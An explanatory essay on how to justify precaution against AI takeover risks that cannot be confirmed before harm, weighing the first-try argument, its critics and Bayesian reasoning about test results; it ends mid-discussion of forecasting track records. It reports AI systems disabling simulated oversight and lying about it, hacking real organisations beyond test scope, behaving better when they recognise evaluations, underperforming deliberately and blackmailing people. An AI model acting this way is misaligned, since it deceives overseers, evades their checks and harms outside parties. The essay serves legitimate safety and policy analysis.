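# Justifying precaution about AI risks that cannot be confirmed before harm occurs

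## What it means that a risk cannot be confirmed in time

Precaution means giving something up now to reduce a possible harm that nobody has shown to be real. Governments do this routinely with medicines and food additives, where later evidence usually shows whether the precaution was worthwhile. Some of the dangers that researchers attribute to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are different. If an AI system permanently took control from humanity, that event would confirm the warnings but leave no chance to act on them. Such a case lacks confirmation in time, which is evidence that settles whether a danger is real while people can still prevent the harm. Experts on the technology disagree sharply about what a government should do without such confirmation.

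In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a government must decide on a new AI system. On the government's scale for comparing outcomes, a safe system is worth +30, a catastrophe is worth −170, and never building the system is worth 0. The government can also impose a one-year hold. The hold itself is worth −1, but the extra year of work turns a quarter of would-be catastrophes into safe outcomes. The government's advisers initially put the probability of catastrophe at 10%.

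Before the decision, the advisers can run many tests, but they cannot give the system real power and see how it uses that power.

### The first-try argument

The best-known argument that this missing test has no substitute is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. The book is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and the problem of aligning it, meaning giving it goals that people can live with. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the period when AI is too weak to kill everyone from the later period when a superintelligence could do so if it preferred to.

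*A Closer Look at Before and After*, a supplement on the book's website, argues that engineers can survive failed experiments only Before, yet their methods have to work After. In its view, the two situations differ in the respect that matters most, because an AI really has the option of taking over only After. Any inference from one to the other therefore depends on a theory of how an AI's thinking changes as it grows more capable and its options widen. According to the supplement, the first full test of that theory comes After, when a wrong answer is fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a co-worker, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would be safe as dictator of the country. Bob may behave well in the town, but the townspeople are watching and can still refuse him the job, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

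Researchers could try to trick a weaker AI into believing it can win. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI gullible enough to mistake fake weapons for real ones is not the AI anyone needs to worry about.

In a later essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Yudkowsky discusses space probes. NASA launched the Mars Observer in September 1992, at a cost of $813 million, and lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics and had flown earlier probes, but no test on the ground would have reproduced those eleven months accurately. Yudkowsky grants that the earlier probes taught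 NASA a good deal and that the mission might have failed sooner without them, but those lessons were not enough to prevent the loss.

That concession matters because the argument can be mistaken for a claim that nobody can learn anything beforehand. Joe Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) had already distinguished having to succeed the first time from being unable to learn beforehand. The first is common and usually harmless. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is in this position, since a person who dies of poison learns nothing from the mistake, yet people don't worry about it. A first try becomes alarming when failure is reasonably likely. On Carlsmith's reading, much of the worry about AI is that people also cannot learn enough from safer situations that resemble the dangerous one. Engineers did learn enough that way before the Moon landing, which worked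 the first time.

Carlsmith also questions whether there has to be a point at which a single AI system could defeat everyone else. People could try to prevent this by keeping power spread widely enough. A point at which many AI agents could together defeat everyone else looks harder to avoid, and if there is one, people will not necessarily know when they are passing it.

In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, disputes that there is a sharp line between the failures people survive and one that would kill everyone. Barak argues that AI capabilities have so far grown continuously, so failures should also grow in size, and people should see plenty of them before any could be fatal to everyone. If disaster came anyway, it would be because humanity "had many shots and missed them all". In the comments, one participant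 objects that people would still have to extrapolate from the failures they survive to the one they would not. Another makes the difficulty more precise by supposing that AIs above some capability level X can reliably hide bad intentions, while takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level Y. Researchers could then study only the AIs that deceive too clumsily to escape notice, but would need conclusions that hold all the way up to Y. A third replies that a change of conditions does not by itself show that results will fail to carry over, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

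A failed takeover attempt could also serve as a cruder early warning. An AI with a one-in-ten chance of success might try anyway if it expected stronger AIs to replace it. Its failure would be very informative, but nobody can count on such an attempt happening.

As a reader of Yudkowsky's essay observed, the disagreement is largely about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will still be true of stronger ones. Neither side's argument settles this. Yudkowsky and Soares make a good case that no decisive test is available beforehand, but people might still learn a lot from the tests that are available. Barak gives good reasons to expect partial evidence, but such evidence can fall well short of confirming a risk in time.

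### Three ways of being untestable

The word "untestable" covers three situations that people often run together.

Observation can never support or undermine some claims, such as the claim that an AI system has a hostile wish that will never affect anything it does. A government can safely ignore this claim, since a wish without effects does no harm.

Other claims can be settled only by the harm itself. "This system would seize power if it could" is a definite prediction, and events might one day show whether it is true, but by then it would be too late to prevent the harm. A reviewer for Lawfare, a law and national security publication, called the central thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* unproven and doubted that Yudkowsky and Soares could settle the questions on which it depends. That is a fair description of this kind of claim. It is a milder criticism than calling the claim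 unfalsifiable, as Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) do in the title of their essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

Partial evidence can make other claims more or less likely before harm occurs. One example is the claim that AI systems sometimes deceive the people overseeing them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped to prepare, describes a laboratory experiment in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, produced false statements about what they had done. This is evidence about a disposition to deceive, although it comes from an artificial setting and from systems much weaker than those the warnings concern. The survey also notes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes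 good behaviour in a test less reassuring than it used to be.

Precaution is hardest to justify when it rests on claims that only the harm itself could settle. In practice, these claims nearly always come mixed with others that evidence can make more or less likely. Bengio and colleagues say that a loss of control would require an AI with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Evaluators can measure capabilities, though imperfectly, and governments can find out where companies deploy their systems. Tests are least able to show propensity, in particular what an AI would do if it had a real chance of escaping human control.

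### Some terms for weighing the evidence

A prior is the probability someone gives to a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence. In the invented case, the advisers' 10% is their prior before the next test result comes in.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence by dividing the probability of an observation if a claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. An observation with a ratio of 1 does not change the probability of the claim. Suppose a dangerous system would pass a certain safety test 90% of the time, because it behaves well when watched, and a safe system would pass 99% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a pass, for the claim that the system is dangerous, is 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91. If the initial probability of danger is 10%, a pass lowers it only to about 9%. A failure has a ratio of 0.10 / 0.01, or 10, and raises the probability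 to about 53%. A test can therefore provide strong evidence of danger when a system fails but almost no reassurance when it passes.

When every result that advisers are likely to see has a likelihood ratio close to 1, their final probability will be close to their prior. The central question about untestable risks is whether this weakens the case for acting or only makes the decision depend more on the prior.

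A false alarm means taking precautions against a danger that does not exist, as when the government holds back a safe system and loses 1 without preventing any harm. A missed danger means going ahead when the danger is real, as when the government approves the system at once and the outcome is −170. A missed danger becomes obvious once the harm occurs, but a government that refuses a safe system forever may never find out that it was wrong. A record of past precautions can therefore look better or worse than it should.

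A choice is irreversible if nobody can undo it without unacceptable losses once they know more. Yudkowsky gives the example of Viking 1, a lander that NASA had designed to accept software updates from Earth so that engineers could correct mistakes after launch. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, so engineers could not correct the error, and NASA lost the lander permanently. People fear that an AI that resists being changed or shut down would likewise prevent them from correcting their mistakes.

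### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for a broader form of this problem that governments face across AI policy. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work or even do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious damage.

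They trace the dilemma to two causes. One is a gap in scientific understanding. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and tests before release do not reliably predict its behaviour in the real world. The other is that companies know things governments do not, including what safety problems arose during development and how models performed on internal tests. More research would help with the first cause, and disclosure would help with the second.

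Acting early and waiting for conclusive evidence both have real drawbacks. Early rules can become outdated. For example, some existing rules decide which AI models need closer attention by the amount of computing power used to train them. Developers have since found ways to improve models by spending more computing power when the model is in use, and a threshold based on training may miss this. Waiting is a problem because major laws typically take years to draft and implement, while the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month. A government that starts only when the evidence is conclusive will finish well after that.

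For many of the risks in the survey, waiting eventually produces evidence. If criminals use AI for fraud, victims come forward and investigators can count them. People are harmed in the meantime, but society survives and can use the data to respond. Loss of control is a harder case because, in its severe versions, the conclusive evidence a government is waiting for may be the catastrophe itself. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider loss of control implausible while others take human extinction seriously, and they describe its "likelihood, nature, and timing" as uncertain. In stating the dilemma, they leave open whether acting too early or waiting too long is the worse error, and by how much, and the survey makes no policy recommendations.

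One common reaction is that without evidence of danger a government has no grounds for restriction. The opposite reaction is that where there is no second chance there can be no waiting, so development must stop now. The first treats a missing proof as if it were a low probability, and the second lets the size of the harm stand in for a high one. A government that wants to do better than either has several things to work out:

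1. which parts of the warning tests can reach, and which they cannot;
2. what probability to give the danger without a decisive test;
3. how the cost of a false alarm compares with the cost of a missed danger;
4. what it could learn by waiting, and how long a delay is worth its cost;
5. which decision rule to use if the probability deserves little trust, the precautionary principle being one candidate;
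6. whether the same reasoning would also forbid things that it plainly should not;
7. which measure to adopt, what should trigger it, and what would justify lifting it.

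## Separating what can be tested from what cannot

The chain below splits a warning that an AI system will take power from people into finer parts than capability, propensity and opportunity. Each link assumes that the ones above it hold.

| Link | What evidence can show today | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds a powerful enough system | How fast capabilities are growing and what companies are building | Whether the growth continues far enough |
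| It has harmful aims | How models behave in tests and in ordinary use | What a model would do with a real chance of taking power |
| It hides them | Whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour | Concealment so good that it leaves no trace |
| It could succeed | Skill at separate tasks, such as breaking into computer networks | Whether those skills would defeat a society that fights back |
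| Nobody stops it | How well monitors catch misbehaviour in trials | How people would act in a real emergency |

The probability of the catastrophe is the product of the probabilities of the links. In the invented case, the system will exist if the government approves it, so the advisers can treat the first link as certain. They might then reach their 10% by assigning, for illustration, 50% to harmful aims, 80% to concealment, 50% to the ability to succeed and 50% to a failure to stop the system (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1). If better monitoring persuaded them to lower the last figure to 25%, the total would fall to 5%, although they had learned nothing about the system's aims. Evidence can therefore change the probability of a catastrophe even when the central claim about the system's aims cannot be tested.

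Each figure has to be the probability of that link given the earlier ones. An AI that conceals its aims well enough to fool its testers is probably also harder to stop, so advisers who use the rate at which people stop misbehaving AI systems in general will underestimate the probability of disaster. The chain also describes only one route to disaster. Criminals could do great harm with an obedient system even if none of the links about the AI's aims held, so misuse needs a separate chain.

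AI companies have begun to publish arguments of this kind. *Risk Report* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides the case about misaligned models into eight claims. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If such misalignment did exist, the company thinks it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would limit a catastrophic harm. Much of the case therefore depends on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely, which is the hardest claim to test.

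Splitting the warning also shows where people disagree. In the discussion under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Barak objects to treating takeover as a single event, because the skills for hacking and for making biological weapons are likely to arrive at different times. But Barak accepts that AI models will eventually run much of the world's infrastructure, and that they could cause damage up to human extinction if they all suddenly turned malicious together. Barak's dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares is mostly about whether harmful aims would stay hidden until then.

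### Evidence about aims

Some of the most informative evidence about aims has come from a test that went wrong. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

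AISI's researchers then re-created the exercise in simulation to find out why. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. The model also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly.

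The incident is evidence against the assumption that present training reliably produces models that keep to their limits when those limits prevent them from succeeding. It doesn't show that a model wants power, because a system that pursues its assigned task too single-mindedly would behave in much the same way. For the chain, the incident makes some form of harmful aim more likely but provides much less evidence about a patient, concealed one.

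### What a clean record is worth

Most of the time tests turn up nothing alarming, and advisers need a way to decide how much comfort to take from that. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% gives odds of 0.10 / 0.90, or 1 to 9. Suppose the government's new system passes all its tests, and assume for simplicity that a safe system always would. The likelihood ratio is then the probability that a dangerous system would pass them too.

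If a dangerous system would pass nine times in ten, the odds become 1/9 × 0.9, or 1 to 10, and the probability of danger is 1/11, or 9.1%. If it would pass only one time in ten, the odds fall to 1 to 90 and the probability to 1.1%. If it would always pass, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at the advisers' initial 10%.

The test results are identical in all three cases. What differs is the advisers' opinion of how a dangerous system would behave under test, and two advisers who disagree about that will go on disagreeing however carefully they read the results. (Whether any of the three answers is low enough for approval depends on the break-even probability, the probability of harm above which a precaution is worth its cost.)

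Further tests provide more evidence of safety only if they could catch dangerous systems that earlier tests missed. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and each test has a one-in-ten chance of catching a dangerous system, independently of the other tests. Twenty-two clean results would lower the probability of danger to about 1.1%, as would one clean result from a test that catches 90% of dangerous systems. But if nine out of ten dangerous systems can recognise and pass every test, while the tenth fails at once, the first clean result lowers the probability to 9.1% and the next twenty-one leave it there. The later tests don't help because a dangerous system that recognised and passed the first will do the same with the rest.

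A large clean record is evidence that bad behaviour is rare, but the search behind it can miss cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed some relevant transcripts. Anthropic found the fourth case later, while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

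That result would be very surprising if Claude models often broke into outside systems, so it is strong evidence that they do not. It is much weaker evidence about a model that would misuse power only once it had a good prospect of keeping it, because such a model's transcripts would look much like the ones Anthropic searched. Failing to find incidents is also evidence of their absence only to the extent that the search would have detected them, and the first search missed one because of a gap Anthropic did not know about.

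The same reasoning applies when a developer combines several kinds of evidence. Anthropic supports its claim that unnoticed severe misalignment is very unlikely with four narrower claims, about experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, the training of the current models, and direct tests of alignment. Anthropic rates none of the four more strongly than "unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case because their likelihood ratios multiply, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. If both earlier and current models recognised their tests, past experience and the latest results would share a weakness, and multiplying the ratios would give too much reassurance.

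### Why silence and alarm cannot both count for the danger

Bayes' rule also means that people who believe in the danger cannot expect a test, on average, to raise their estimate of it. Suppose the advisers start with a 10% probability of danger, and a dangerous system passes nine times in ten. The probability of a clean record is then 99%, because 90% of systems are safe and another 9% are dangerous but pass. A clean record would lower the probability of danger to 9.1%. An alarm, which has a 1% chance, would raise it to 100%, because in this simplified case only dangerous systems set one off. The average is 0.99 × 9.1% + 0.01 × 100%, which equals the original 10%.

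An adviser's expected probability of danger after a test must equal the probability before it, since otherwise the adviser would already have reason to change it. So if failing the test would raise the adviser's estimate of the danger, passing must lower it, at least slightly. An adviser who treats a failure as proof that the AI has bad aims and a pass as proof that it is cunning breaks this rule. If both results pointed to danger, the adviser should have raised the probability before running the test.

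The two changes in confidence need not be the same size, as these figures show. So Yudkowsky and Soares can cite cases of AI models blackmailing people in experiments, and give little weight to the models' usual friendliness, without contradicting themselves. But they should become slightly less confident in their view each time a model has an opportunity to misbehave and does not take it.

An absence of warning signs can even be evidence of danger, if a dangerous system is more likely than a safe one to show none. An investigator might reason that honest models make careless mistakes, so a perfect record looks rehearsed. In that case, careless mistakes must count as evidence of safety, and the investigator should be willing to say so before seeing any.

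### When models recognise the test

Models are getting better at recognising tests, as Bengio and colleagues noted, and this raises the chance that a dangerous model would pass. AISI researchers track this as part of a wider question about how easily people can catch an AI system doing something undesirable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI published the findings in December 2026 with a summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one set of tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

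A test can still be useful if the model recognises it, as long as the model doesn't behave differently as a result. There is little published evidence on whether it does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far awareness of being tested changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic does report that in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits, readings of the model's internal states linked such awareness to a concrete choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. These figures show that awareness is increasingly involved in what the model does, but not whether the model would have behaved worse without it.

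In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, a close relative of Mythos 5.2, a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the cheating rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covers a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

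Even so, the figures can be used to calculate how much less a test reveals when the model has been warned. Suppose that an honest model never cheats and that successive runs are independent. A model with Fable 5.2's tendencies gets through a run cleanly 66% of the time without the warning and 93% of the time with it. Its chance of ten clean runs is therefore about 1.6% without the warning and 48% with it, compared with 100% for an honest model. Advisers who began with even odds that the model was a cheat would, after ten clean runs, put the probability at about 1.5% without the warning and 33% with it. If a model can recognise a test unaided, its testers are in the same position as if they had warned it, and they may not know it.

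Fable 5.2 also did well on peralice's wider set of temptations, cheating about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. At first peralice thought Anthropic might have solved the problem, but the model also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. Training had plausibly taught it to avoid things that look like traps, which is useful but not what the tests were meant to measure.

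A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation, and attacked them. If a safe model might do the same because it treats the attack as having no real consequences, then such suspicion weakens a failed test as evidence of danger, as well as a passed test as evidence of safety. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to treat undesired behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their results justify this advice, because the grounds the model gave were invalid and it often attacked where, by its own account, real people would suffer.

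A related worry is that a model could hide a dangerous ability by deliberately failing a test of it. As of late 2025, AISI had found that models could sometimes do this when prompted, but had no evidence that they did it spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Whether models are inclined to do it remains an open question. Successful underperformance looks like ordinary weakness, so the lack of spontaneous examples is better evidence against clumsy attempts than against skilful ones.

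### The charge that the theory cannot fail

If good behaviour proves so little, a sceptic may fairly ask what would count against the warning. Barnett and colleagues, the co-founders of Mechanize, raise this objection in their November 2025 essay. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory supported by evidence, without demanding that they produce a hostile superintelligence. They argue that a theory of how AI training works should predict something about existing systems, and they call it "functionally unfalsifiable" if all its predictions concern future superintelligence.

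Yudkowsky and Soares cite evidence from existing systems, including models that blackmailed people in experiments, cheated on coding tasks, praised Hitler, flattered users excessively and drew some users into delusions. They regard these behaviours as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that the behaviours are all recognisably human, and rare. They compare suspicion of friendly AI to suspicion of a co-worker who brings in home-made cookies. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison the office, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

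The analogy to a co-worker who brings cookies rightly shows that friendliness is no reason for alarm. A poisoner is about as likely to bring cookies as a kind colleague is, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the cookies barely change the prior probability of poisoning. People eat them without worry because long experience with colleagues has made that prior extremely low. Nobody has comparable experience with AI systems more capable than humans, so the analogy doesn't justify an equally low prior for harm from them.

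Barnett and colleagues would say that experience is accumulating, since millions of people use AI every day and hardly ever catch it plotting. S.K.'s point-by-point reply to the essay says that existing models have nothing to gain by trying, which fits the argument about Before and After. That makes the everyday record weaker evidence about what a much stronger system would do, but it is still good evidence against theories that AI systems would attack people whatever their chances of success.

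One part of the theory is more testable than the label "unfalsifiable" suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that what an AI ends up wanting isn't related in any simple, predictable way to what its developers trained it for. They support this by analogy with evolution, since evolved creatures often have surprising tastes. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can shape a brain only through the genome, which holds little information, whereas AI training directly adjusts every internal number in the network. They see training as more like a person's upbringing, which they say shapes values fairly predictably. A reader of their reposted essay objects that developers adjust all those numbers through a simple scoring rule, which would itself fit into a genome, so their control is less precise than it sounds.

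Researchers can already gather evidence on that disagreement by training models towards a chosen aim and observing what the models pursue in unfamiliar situations. If the results matched the intended aim closely and kept doing so as models grew more capable, the claim about training would lose support. The charge of unfalsifiability applies most strongly to the remaining claim, that results from weaker systems will stop holding once an AI can win.

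### Whether gradual progress allows correction

Barnett and colleagues share Barak's view that people will get more than one try. They describe a long continuum from an AI with no power to one that could take over the world, and they place Microsoft somewhere in the middle, because nobody could simply switch it off but it couldn't conquer the world either. They expect AI systems to pass through this middle range too, which leaves time for correction. They point out that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

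That is real evidence about visible faults, but less direct evidence about hidden aims, because correction starts with somebody noticing a problem. The same cycle of release and repair would remove the visible signs of a bad aim whether or not it removed the aim. S.K. illustrates this with *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which a company improves its AI step by step, and the developers overlook the misalignment of an intermediate version because they cannot read its reasoning. The story shows that gradual progress and an unpleasant surprise are compatible, though it is not evidence that things will go this way.

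Barak has a better argument for the continuum than the record of past repairs. Early signs would be missing only if many generations of AI hid their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, which Barak considers very unlikely. Another participant in that discussion largely agrees that researchers will be able to study AIs that hide their intentions, but lists ways the study could go badly. The AIs would be trying to avoid detection, the researchers might be in a great hurry, and there may be few distinct models to examine because capable ones are expensive to create.

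Barak's argument gives the warning a testable consequence. If models commonly hide harmful aims, some should hide them badly enough for researchers to notice. If many successive models were capable enough to attempt concealment but not to do it well, and none showed any sign of it, that would be evidence against the danger. The incidents of 2026 don't settle the question, since Mythos 5 hardly concealed its attacks. They do show that models whose ordinary conduct looks good can have serious faults that an accident reveals.

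### Predicting the end without the path

Defenders of the warning answer more generally that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly have decayed after an hour, although nobody can say in which minute. A weak player facing the best chess program can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move. By their argument, the lack of predictions about next year's AI models is no reason to dismiss a prediction about where AI development ends.

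These examples work because there are independent grounds for predicting the endpoint. Physicists have measured decay rates, and the chess program has an explicit goal, fixed rules and a long record of victories. The disputes about AI include whether there is a contest at all, whether the AI would want to win it and what winning would mean. Many predictions about an endpoint also imply predictions about what happens before it. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth may not know its colour, but can say where to point a telescope next month. It is fair to ask anyone who is highly confident of an AI catastrophe for a similar intermediate prediction.

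Another reply is that some dangers inherently have no early signs, which is partly why they are dangerous. People tend to repair faults that show themselves early, so the faults that remain once a system is powerful will disproportionately be ones that gave no early sign. A reader of Barnett and colleagues adds that if there are logical grounds to expect a behaviour only in very capable systems, its absence from weaker ones does not refute the argument. The reader also complains that when researchers produce the behaviour in a laboratory, sceptics dismiss the set-up as artificial.

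Both replies show that "no danger" does not follow from "no early signs", but neither gives a reason to think the danger is likely. A fault that leaves no traces looks the same beforehand as no fault at all, so the missing signs cannot make either more probable. If nobody can test whether a system would seize power given the chance, a developer's assurance that it would not is as hard to check as the warning that it would. Untestability alone is no reason to favour either claim, but great confidence in either should arouse suspicion when neither the evidence nor the mechanism supports it.

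### When untestability counts against a claim

Whether a warning should be doubted because it can't be tested depends on why it can't be. Sometimes the mechanism it describes rules out a test, but sometimes people make the warning untestable afterwards, to save it from a result it didn't predict.

Suppose an adviser puts the probability that an AI system is dangerous at 10% and says, before the government tests it, that a dangerous system would pass half the time. If the system passes, the estimate should fall to about 5.3%. Instead, the adviser now says that a dangerous system would have recognized the test and passed it, and keeps the estimate at 10%. This is unjustified, because the adviser changed the expected pass rate only after seeing the result. Another adviser, who explained in advance why a dangerous system would nearly always pass, can justifiably stay near 10%. A government can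 tell these cases apart by having its advisers write down their expected pass rates before the test.

An adviser may revise the pass rate after the test if there is independent evidence for doing so. For example, evidence in the records that the system had identified the test is a reason to trust a pass less, whatever the result turned out to be. Explaining away a pass is illegitimate when the only reason for doing so is to protect the claim.

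A mechanism that really explains why evidence is missing will also have other consequences. For example, a capable AI with harmful aims would behave well under observation only if it could tell tests from real use, and AISI's findings suggest that some models increasingly can. Its behaviour would also have to depend on that judgement, and peralice's experiment is a first, small indication that models' behaviour sometimes does. The claim also implies that models which are bad at telling the difference should occasionally give themselves away. Any of these could have turned out otherwise, which would have weakened the claim. The accusation about the poisoned cookies has no such support, and someone who insists that the co-worker is waiting for a better opportunity is adding an assumption to protect it.

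Proponents should also discount contrary evidence only where the claim's mechanism applies. If they argue that AI systems will conceal their aims once they can do so reliably, they have a reason to discount good behaviour from systems with that ability, but not from systems too weak to conceal anything. Nor does the argument justify discounting a failure to find hostile aims with methods that do not depend on what the system chooses to show. Someone who extends the excuse to every new case as it arises has abandoned the mechanism and is refusing to accept that the claim could be wrong.

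Barak asked the other side what evidence from current AI systems would change their expectations. One participant named near-zero failure rates on safety-related tasks that models can already do properly, including never lying in their written reasoning and never deleting a user's code. Another suggestion was a complete human understanding of the inner workings of GPT-2 Small, a language model that is tiny by present standards. The participant doubted that success would change their overall view, but said it would shift their expectations substantially. This answer is useful because it gives developers specific goals and commits the participant to changing their expectations if developers succeed. Sceptics should likewise name a laboratory result that they would not dismiss as artificial.

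## Setting a probability without a decisive test

The advisers reached 10% by multiplying four figures chosen for illustration. A real government would want to know where such figures come from. Forecasters can try to convince a sceptic by appealing to past cases, a theory of how the event would happen, or their own judgement. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that none of these can support an estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They conclude that governments should not base costly restrictions on such estimates.

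### Past cases

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers. Forecasters call this comparison group a reference class, and choosing one always takes some judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that estimates for car accidents might vary by 20% depending on which records are used, which is good enough for insurance. The choice matters more for unusual events. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, gives the example of Greece's possible exit from the eurozone. No country had ever left, but forecasters could still compare the case with other failed negotiations or with withdrawals from other international agreements.

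Human extinction caused by AI is much less like anything on record. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these bears on whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

The history of AI has a similar weakness as evidence. Suppose developers had released 100 models without a catastrophe. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet, gives 1/(100 + 2), or about 1%, for the next release. That would be a reasonable starting point if the next model resembled the earlier ones. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that at some point a new model will be able to win a conflict with humanity, which the earlier ones had no chance of doing.

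### Theories, and parts that have precedents

A good enough theory can let people estimate the risk of an event that has never been recorded. Nobody has seen a catastrophic asteroid impact, for example, but scientists can estimate the risk of one. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and they use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often much larger ones occur. Scientists use data from nuclear tests and some physics to estimate how big an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

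Narayanan and Kapoor say nothing comparable exists for AI. Some researchers have tried to predict how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it must match the human brain's. That assumption is much shakier than the physics of asteroids, and it does not address loss of control.

Tokson (2024), a law professor, replies in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that forecasters can estimate the parts of the scenario even if the whole has no precedent. He divides the scenario into the development of AI more capable than humans, a failure to align it, and the extinction of a displaced species. Forecasters can base the first estimate on areas where machines already outperform people, from chess to standardised tests, and the second on past failures, such as a system that was supposed to sort data quickly and deleted it instead. They can base the third on invasive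 species and on humans, who have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level. They then multiply the three probabilities.

Carlsmith had already made an estimate of this kind, for the period to 2070. Hadshar lists the figures:

- 65% that people will be able to build powerful, goal-directed AI systems at an acceptable cost;
- 80% that they will have strong incentives to do so;
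- 40% that systems which never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than superficially attractive ones which do;
- 65% that some systems will then seek power on a scale that causes, say, over $1 trillion of damage.

The product is about 14%. Carlsmith's figure for an existential catastrophe, which requires further steps, was 5%.

Tokson's reply successfully answers the claim that history offers no guidance, but the resulting probability is still imprecise. Each precedent requires a further judgement before it applies. Nobody designed invasive species to be useful to the animals they displaced, for example, and people disagree about how much that difference from AI matters. If reasonable people could assign each of Tokson's three parts a probability anywhere from 20% to 80%, the product could be anywhere from 0.8% to 51%.

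The number of steps also affects the answer. One forecaster who has used such chains suspects that people drift towards 50% when they cannot picture a step clearly. Four steps at 50% give about 6%, while eight give 0.4%, so an analyst could make the same danger look much smaller by splitting it into more steps. The best protection is to check the product against a direct estimate of the overall probability and investigate any large difference.

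### Judgement and track records

Without past cases or an agreed theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement. People often trust a forecaster's judgement without a full explanation if earlier forecasts turned out well. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record cannot justify this trust for forecasts of AI extinction, partly because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to such a different subject, and partly because ordinary scoring hardly penalises people who exaggerate small risks.

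They support the second point with a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, answer different sets of questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G would overestimate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. They ask how many forecasts it would take to have a 95% chance that F's record looks better than G's.

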